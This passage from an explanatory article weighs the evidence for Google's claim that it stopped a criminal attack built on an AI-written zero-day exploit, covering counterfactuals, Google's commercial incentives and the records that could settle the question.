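The first two would support Google's claim. The third would weaken it, because the group might not have been able to carry out a mass attack even without the patch. The fourth would at least partly contradict it, and is hard to rule out while victims do not know which tool had the flaw.

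### Would the attack have gone ahead without Google?

Nobody can observe what the criminals would have done if Google had not found their script. The best evidence is the group's history, but it is biased because it includes only attacks that took place. When criminals abandon a plan, they leave no victims and few traces, so outsiders do not know what share of planned campaigns go ahead.

Someone else might have stopped the attack if Google hadn't, because the faulty exception was in public code and any researcher with a good AI model could have found it. If a researcher would otherwise have reported it a week later, Google's warning gave the tool's users one extra week. That week could still have been enough to prevent the attack if the criminals had planned it for then.

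Doubts about the four conditions add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With 90% for each, it is about 66%. Being 90% sure that Google prevented the attack would require being more than 97% sure of each condition. A reader can therefore find every step of Google's account believable and still doubt the headlines that say most firmly that it prevented the attack.

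The calculation is unfair to Google in that it treats prevention as all or nothing. A patch that only some owners had installed would still have made the attack smaller, and Google and the vendor would deserve credit for that.

### What outsiders have checked

Joyce, the former National Security Agency official who saw the findings early, has commented only on the signs that AI wrote the code. Those signs don't indicate whether the criminals still planned to attack, or how soon. The New York Times also reports that independent researchers agreed with Google that this was the first known case of its kind, but that isn't evidence that Google prevented an attack.

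An OECD database entry, *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), describes the attack as "proactively detected and stopped", but it offers no independent evidence that Google stopped an attack. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to report the database's contents as its official view.

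No vendor, police force or victim appears to have commented publicly on the case by early December 2026. Their silence is weak evidence for or against Google having prevented the attack. A vendor that commented would identify its product, and police often keep quiet during an investigation. There would be no victims whether Google prevented the attack or the criminals would never have carried it out.

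Similar accounts in several news outlets also add little evidence that Google prevented the attack. Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times and CyberScoop all relied on Google's report, its staff or both for their accounts of the disruption.

### Google's interest in the claim

Google has a commercial reason to claim credit for stopping an attack, because a foiled attack is good advertising for the threat intelligence it sells. The May report also promotes Google's AI security tools, including Big Sleep and CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs flaws in code. In its short announcement, Google moves directly from the zero-day case to these tools and concludes that its efforts "prove" AI can help defenders. Neither text shows that the tools helped in this case.

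Google's cautious wording counts in its favor. A company interested only in publicity could have written that it had stopped the attack, as some headlines did. Google also kept the hedge when it apparently removed "likely" from the sentence about AI use. Still, Google lost little publicity by being cautious, since many readers saw the firmer claims in the press.

The vendor knows whether Google reported a real flaw and when, and law enforcement would know whether it received a notice. If Google's claim were false, either could contradict it, and customers who no longer trusted Google's reports would have less reason to pay for its intelligence.

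The risk of exposure makes some parts of Google's account more credible than others. Google would have been reckless to invent the flaw or the warning to the vendor, because the vendor could easily expose the lie. But the vendor probably does not know how many passwords the criminals had or whether they would have attacked. Only Google, the criminals and perhaps the police could say much about that, and the criminals are unlikely to contradict Google publicly. The risk of exposure therefore does little to deter Google from exaggerating how close the attack was. Google could also have exaggerated without being dishonest, since investigators who find a dangerous exploit may overestimate how soon someone would have used it.

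### Records that would settle the matter

Several kinds of records could replace trust in Google with evidence.

| Record | Who could provide it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| A dated security advisory | The vendor | Which flaw it was, and when the patch came out |
| The criminals' full script | Google | Whether the exploit worked, and on which versions |
| Installation figures | The vendor, or companies that scan the internet | How many owners updated, and how quickly |
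| Login and attack logs | Administrators, hosting companies, operators of decoy servers | Whether anyone used the exploit before or after the patch |
| Court records | Police and prosecutors | The criminals' passwords, targets and planned date |

The advisory and the script would be the easiest to obtain. With both, an outside researcher could install the old version and test the reported errors. Installation figures would be harder to collect for an open-source tool, though researchers can sometimes estimate them from scans if the login page shows the version number.

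Logs could disprove the claim that the exploit caused no damage if they showed even one login that skipped the second check the way the script does, because that would mean someone had used the flaw. Finding no such login would not fully prove the claim, and it would be reassuring only if many administrators had searched logs that went back far enough.

A court case would offer the best evidence of the criminals' intentions. Google's claim would be much stronger if messages between the partners showed that they had thousands of passwords and had agreed on a date for the attack. If the messages instead showed that the group had abandoned the script before the patch came out, Google would have helped fix a dangerous flaw but would not have prevented this attack.
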